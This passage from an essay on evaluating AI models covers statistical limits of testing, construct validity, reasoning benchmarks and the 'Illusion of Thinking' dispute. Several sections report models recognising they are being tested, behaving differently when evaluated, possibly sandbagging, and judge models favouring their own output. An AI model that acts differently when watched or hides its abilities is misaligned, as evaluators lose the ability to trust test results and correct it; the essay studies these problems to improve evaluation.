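Unexpected incidents can also outweigh planned tests. In its safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour as low, up from very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models in cybersecurity evaluations.

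### When a model recognises a test

All the calculations so far assume that a model responds to a test input as it would to the same input in use. Models increasingly show signs of distinguishing tests from real use. OpenAI searched the reasoning in its simulated coding tasks for remarks that showed awareness of being evaluated, and found them in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's tasks and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The rate in the original, real tasks was 0.76%, although several models had carried those out. In Apollo Research's tests, Astra showed such awareness in 41% of samples at a high effort setting and 51% at the maximum.

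If behaviour depends on this recognition, real use is a condition of the kind Srivastava describes. Its frequency is close to 0 in testing and close to 1 in use, so the chance of missing it stays near 100% however many tests the evaluator runs. Reweighting can't help either, because the model takes almost none of the test examples for real use.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, describes the problem as one of identification. If a model can respond to signs of testing, good results can't distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well under those tests but sometimes misbehaves elsewhere. To prove that the second kind can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small open model whose compliance depended on whether the prompt made the evaluation explicit. This doesn't show that any commercial model behaves that way. The argument also doesn't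 require an intention to deceive, since a model may behave differently because test prompts resemble its training data more closely than real requests do.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. UK AISI found that Astra often considered whether its cybersecurity exercise was simulated, but the institute couldn't yet tell how much this affected the model's actions. If the model attacks outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they are fake, the 12% failure rate overstates the danger. But a model that mistook a real system for a simulation could still do damage.

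The evaluator can look at the runs in which the model showed no awareness of being tested. When OpenAI compared only tasks where neither model's reasoning contained signs of this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That makes it less likely that Astra did better because it recognised the tests. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the filter would miss those cases. Apollo Research judged that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, given the high rate of awareness and only three days of testing.

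More realistic tests should make it harder for models to recognize that they are being tested. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models showed test awareness about as often in simulated conversations as in real ones, and much more often in traditional evaluations. Long coding tasks are harder to imitate. OpenAI gave another model pairs of real and simulated Astra tasks and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from perfect imitation.

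### What access to the inside adds

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. They point out that, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box. Tests can reveal a failure but can't show that none exists. The paper recommends "white-box" access to a model's weights and internal activity, which would let auditors search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, retrain the model to uncover dormant abilities and study how it reaches its answers. It also recommends "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

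Casper and colleagues are right about guarantees, but an auditor can sometimes justify the missing assumption. If the tests are a random sample from real use, the 3/m limit is a guarantee about that use. With 10,000 clean tests, auditors could establish a limit of 300 cases per million, which is adequate for a harm that would be tolerable at that rate. Their case is stronger when a single failure would be a disaster, when nobody can sample the future use, or when the model may recognise the test.

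Evaluators would need internal methods to show that a model can't fail in some way, or at least that it lacks what the failure requires. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could detect from the model's internal activity whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of sample conversations. But they acknowledge that methods for reading internal activity are imperfect, and that nobody has scaled a thorough analysis to large models.

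By 2026 developers were using such methods on leading models as additional evidence, not as proof of safety. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic examines internal activity for signs that a model has recognised a test without saying so, and studies what happens when those signals are suppressed. This addresses a question that outputs alone can't answer, but the result depends on whether the signals capture all of the model's recognition, which is hard to verify. OpenAI says it is investigating monitoring based on internal activity.

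Srivastava offers a more optimistic theorem, in which an internal detector helps the evaluator estimate the failure rate in real use. Much of the advantage comes from assuming that the evaluator also has inputs from real use. Srivastava's formula requires about 39,500 of those inputs to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, even if the detector is perfect. If grading is reliable, the evaluator could get the same guarantee without looking inside the model, by running it on 738 of those inputs and grading the answers.

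Internal access is more useful for deciding what to test. If auditors used it to find a set of inputs in which the harmful condition occurred 1% of the time instead of 0.01%, about 300 tests from that set would be as likely to find the condition as 30,000 random ones.

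## Does a score show sound reasoning, ability or usefulness?

Readers may conclude from a high score on a mathematics test that a model reasons soundly, or from a low score that it can't do mathematics. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the quality it is named for. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of intelligence and personality, because nobody could check those tests against direct measurements of the qualities.

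A larger sample gives a better estimate of how often the model succeeds on questions like those in the test, but it can't establish construct validity. If sound reasoning and a shortcut would succeed equally often on every such question, any set of results is equally likely under both, so the results are no evidence of which one the model used.

Suppose a test asks students to simplify 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A student who divides the top and bottom by a common factor gets 1/4, 1/5, 2/5 and 1/2. A student who crosses out the digit that appears in both numbers gets the same values. Repeating the test a thousand times would only confirm that both students score 100%. A single new question, 13/39, separates them, because crossing out the 3s gives 1/9 and the right answer is 1/3. An evaluator who suspects a shortcut therefore needs questions on which the shortcut and sound reasoning give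 different answers.

### Changing the question but not the task

Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple created *GSM-Symbolic*, the earlier example of clustered questions, for this purpose. They used templates to change the names and numbers in school mathematics questions. A model that knows how to solve a question should do about as well on its variants, but every model they tested did worse when the numbers changed. They also added clauses that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer, such as a remark that five of the kiwis in a counting problem were smaller than average. Scores then fell by up to 65%. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, lost about 17 points.

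Small drops of this kind are weak evidence because they can easily occur by chance. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 original questions right and 91 of the altered ones. If seven answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, the exact test for paired results gives a p-value of 0.34. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so the evaluator has to keep them about the same size as the originals. The irrelevant clauses caused drops too large for chance or harder arithmetic to explain, at least in models from 2024.

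Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. A model that remembers the original answer can no longer find it in the list and has to reject every other option. Accuracy fell by 10% to 93% across 16 models, and it fell substantially less for models trained to reason. Accuracy also fell more on public questions than on private ones, which suggests that part of the original score came from recall.

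However, some large models scored below chance on the altered questions, which lost recall alone can't explain. A model guessing at random would still choose "None of the other answers" as often as any other option, so these models must have been avoiding it or favouring particular wrong answers. The alteration therefore also tests whether a model will reject every specific answer, which is a different skill from knowing the right one.

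If a model's score stays the same after an evaluator alters the questions, the evaluator can rule out a large dependence on whatever changed, such as the exact numbers or a familiar answer option, but the model may still be using other shortcuts. If the score falls, either the model relied on the original form or the new questions are harder. To tell which, the evaluator needs a control, such as people's scores on both versions.

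### Right answers from invalid reasoning

Final answers can't show whether the steps were sound, so an evaluator who cares about soundness has to grade the steps. Language models could do this cheaply, and *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do it. Its dataset, VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning"), has 1,001 flawed solutions to school and competition mathematics problems that all reach the expected final answer. To create the flaws, the researchers removed a necessary fact from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or had a model write a circular argument.

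Nine reasoning models graded each solution from 0 to 3. Any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw. The models also solved the original problems and graded two control sets, in which the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong. A group of 195 people did the same tasks on a subset of easier problems.

| Task | Accuracy of the nine models | Accuracy of people |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
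| Accept sound reasoning with a right answer | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Reject flawed reasoning with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Reject flawed reasoning with a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

A grader that solved each problem and compared only the final answers could get a perfect score on both control sets but would miss every flaw in VAIR. The control sets therefore can't distinguish a model that checks reasoning from one that checks only answers, however many solutions they contain. On VAIR, OpenAI's o1 detected 25.2% of the flaws, GPT-5 detected 51.6% and Claude Fable 5 did best with 83.4%.

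Sun and colleagues also took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to each final answer. The models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of them, although the reasoning hadn't changed. These rejections were correct, since a wrong answer is a fair reason to reject a solution, but they show how much the earlier verdicts had depended on the answer.

The exact rates depend on how strict a grader should be. People were close to chance at noticing deleted steps, perhaps because a competent reader can fill in a gap without thinking of it as an error. One "circular" solution justified its answer of 20 trucks by noting that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make the required 60 vehicles. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, which Sun and colleagues count as a failure, but the solution does check that the answer meets the conditions, and some teachers would accept it.

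VAIR shows that a high score for solving problems is poor evidence that a model can check reasoning. An evaluator who uses a model to grade steps should therefore include some flawed solutions with right answers and measure how many the model accepts. VAIR tests models as graders of other solutions, so it can't show how often the models' own correct answers come from faulty steps.

### What the written reasoning can show

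Even a perfect grader can grade only the text a model produces, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) describes several experiments on this. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps of some open models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half the steps barely lowered the scores. A group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't decline. A model the group trained only on correct reasoning still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution.

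Much of this evidence comes from small open models, and the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed acknowledged that it may not apply to the newest commercial ones. Outsiders can't easily check this without access to those models' full reasoning.

Whether a reader needs to know how a model reached its answer depends on what they want from the text. A mathematician who asks for a proof can check it without knowing how the model found it. But someone who wants to predict whether the model will be right next time needs to know what produces its answers. Sound written steps are weaker evidence of that, and an apparent mistake in the steps doesn't prove that the answer depended on it.

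### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues made an influential argument that low scores revealed a basic limit of reasoning models. They used four kinds of puzzle that they could enlarge without changing the rules. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

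Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude began to fail at about eight disks, or 255 moves. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve planning problems.

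Some of the failures were due to the test. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet the evaluators had marked the models wrong on such cases. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) used only solvable cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people, but it struggled with five pairs when the boat held three.

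Lawsen also blamed the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes about 82,000, which is more than the 64,000 that Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could use. But Lawsen conceded that most models failed with fewer than nine disks, when the answers were well below the limit, and suggested that the models ended long answers before reaching it. When asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models did very well, though there were only a few trials. That program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have reproduced it from their training data.

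Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time to shorten each answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at around eight disks, so answer length can't fully explain the failure.

Small errors in carrying out the moves explain more. If each move is independently right with probability q, all m moves in a solution are right with probability qᵐ.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
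|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 13 | 8,191 | practically zero | 0.03% | 44% |

*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) made this calculation for 13 disks and criticised the original study for not comparing its results with such a baseline. In the 99% column, the score collapses between five and ten disks although the model is equally good at every move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) later added empirical support, finding that accuracy on a version of the puzzle with relabelled disks fitted a model of accumulating random errors. A constant error rate doesn't explain everything, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but made a mistake before its fiftieth move with 12.

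If small errors are the problem, correcting them should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, asked for one move at a time and repeated each request until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + [(1 − p)/p]ᵏ).

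When p is 99%, requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one error in a million moves, and a lead of four leaves about one in 100 million. The system made no errors in more than a million moves, enough for 20 disks, using relatively small models that weren't trained to reason. The researchers had divided the task into steps beforehand, so the result shows that models can carry out a very long procedure reliably, but it doesn't show that they can plan one.

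Tools can also change the result. Without them, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes called solvable River Crossing puzzles "logically impossible". When Khan and colleagues let it write and run Python code, it tested its first plan, found that the plan failed, and went on to solve a case with 20 pairs. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, had the same tool but settled on a wrong plan.

The original experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. It shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at writing out long solutions without tools. That is a weakness for anyone who needs such solutions, but it doesn't show that the models couldn't reason about the puzzles.

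### What later models did

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with nine puzzles and somewhat newer models. The models still failed as the puzzles grew, but at different points. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems at levels where the others failed, while only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got past the third level of the Tower of Hanoi. One model's failure at a given level therefore didn't show that the others would fail there too.

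The formula for accumulated errors behind the table above produces a steep fall in performance as puzzles grow, even if every move comes from the right method. Utsho and colleagues use the same formula, but it contradicts their proposal that sound reasoning should get worse gradually and that a sudden collapse therefore points to pattern matching.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The article includes no data to support this. Failures can go out of date quickly, as happened with ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026 that puts models in unfamiliar turn-based games. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%. Later that year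 OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Differences in how the models connected to the games could account for some of that gap, but the earlier scores didn't reflect a limit of reasoning models in general.

### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

A model's *ability* usually means what it can do under the best conditions, not what it did in one test. Let s be its success probability with the evaluator's prompt, tools and effort setting, and let s* be its success probability with the best possible choice of these. By definition,

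s* ≥ s.

A lower confidence limit for s is therefore also a lower limit for s*, but an upper limit for s does not limit how high s* can be. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that s is below about 3%, but a better prompt or a Python tool might raise the success rate to 90%. To treat the 3% as a limit on ability, the evaluator has to assume that the test brought out everything the model can do. Researchers call the attempt to bring out a model's full ability *elicitation*. It includes trying other prompts, supplying tools, allowing more reasoning and sometimes giving the model extra training.

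The evaluator also has to assume that the model's answers reflect its ability and its usual behaviour. A model might deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or respond differently because it detects that it is being tested.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) formalizes this asymmetry. It describes every agent, whether a model or its evaluator, by a *partition* of all possible inputs into classes. The agent can't tell inputs in the same class apart, so it has to respond to them in the same way. One partition *refines* another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates.

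Suppose an evaluator can tell red, green and blue cards apart, but not shades of the same colour. A model that can't tell red from green has to give both the same reply, so it will fail any test that requires different replies. A model that can tell all three colours apart, and also light red from dark red, can pass any colour test the evaluator can grade. But it can also reply as though red and green were the same, and its replies will then be identical to the first model's.

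Mahran makes this precise with the *echo test*. The evaluator sends an input, and the model passes if it returns something the evaluator can't distinguish from that input. Suppose that the evaluator tries every input and that each of its classes contains a possible reply. Then:

- If the model passes every time, its partition refines the evaluator's. It may be exactly as fine or much finer.
- If the model fails, it lacks some distinction that the evaluator can draw, provided that it cooperates. Cooperating means passing whenever its partition allows.

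The first result sets a lower bound on ability, whatever the model's motives. The second requires assuming that the model tried to pass, because a model that could pass may deliberately fail. If a model copies a weaker one exactly, no evaluator who sees only behaviour can detect it. Treating failure on the echo test as a sign of sandbagging would mislead evaluators, since it would flag every model that lacks one of the evaluator's distinctions and miss every model that hides its extra ability perfectly.

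The theorem covers less than the ability to solve problems. A program that copies its input passes the echo test and may be unable to do anything else. Mahran claims only that telling inputs apart is necessary for competence. The theory also assumes that the model remembers nothing between inputs, and nobody can try every input to a language model. The practical conclusion still applies to ordinary tests. A developer who argues from test results alone that a model lacks a dangerous ability is assuming that the model cooperated, and should give reasons for that assumption.

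### A correct proof isn't a success rate

Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem in one shot. This famous open problem is to determine how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning, but mathematicians can check the proof without seeing the reasoning. A computer can check a proof written in Lean. A correct proof also sets a lower bound on the model's ability, because the model did solve the problem. A benchmark score could not have shown that this proof was correct or that the model could solve this problem.

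A single proof is very weak evidence of how often a model would succeed on similar problems. To estimate that, an evaluator would need to know how many open problems the model attempted and how many attempts failed. If a model succeeds in its only attempt at a problem, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its success probability is 2.5% to 100%. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the interval is 0.003% to 0.56%. The successful proof would be equally correct in both cases. People also usually hear about the problems a model solved and not the ones it failed, so famous successes aren't a random sample of its work.

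If a mathematician guides a model to a proof, the proof sets a lower bound on what they can do together. It doesn't show what the model would have done alone or with a user who knew less mathematics.

### Level on benchmarks but not at work

Usefulness depends on what someone wants done. Suppose two models have the same score on an index that combines many benchmarks. A research organisation gives both models tasks from its own work and has people grade the results against the standard it expects of its employees. One model averages 82% and the other 65%.

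Most benchmarks set a definite problem and check the answer. Research also requires judgement about what is worth doing and which findings to report. A model could be excellent at answering set questions and still judge these things badly. Adding more benchmark questions would make the index more precise but would not reveal this gap.

An average of 65% or 82% is a grade for the quality of the results, not the share of tasks done acceptably, so it doesn't show that a model could take over most of the work. If none of the results met the employee standard, someone would still have to improve every one.

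A law firm might find a different gap between the models, or the opposite ranking. Like the hospital choosing a model for its doctors, it would do best to test the models on a sample of its own work, using graders who don't know which model produced each result.

Such a test can be small if the differences are large. Suppose a firm gives two models the same 20 tasks, chosen at random from last month's work, and finds an average gap of 17 points. If the standard deviation of the gap across tasks is 25 points, the standard error of the average is 5.6 points and the 95% interval is about 5 to 29 points. The firm would learn more about which model to buy from these 20 tasks than from 10,000 questions on a benchmark where the two models score the same.

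Grading would be the main expense, and using one of the two models as the grader could bias the result. Sun and colleagues cite research in which models used as judges favoured their own output.
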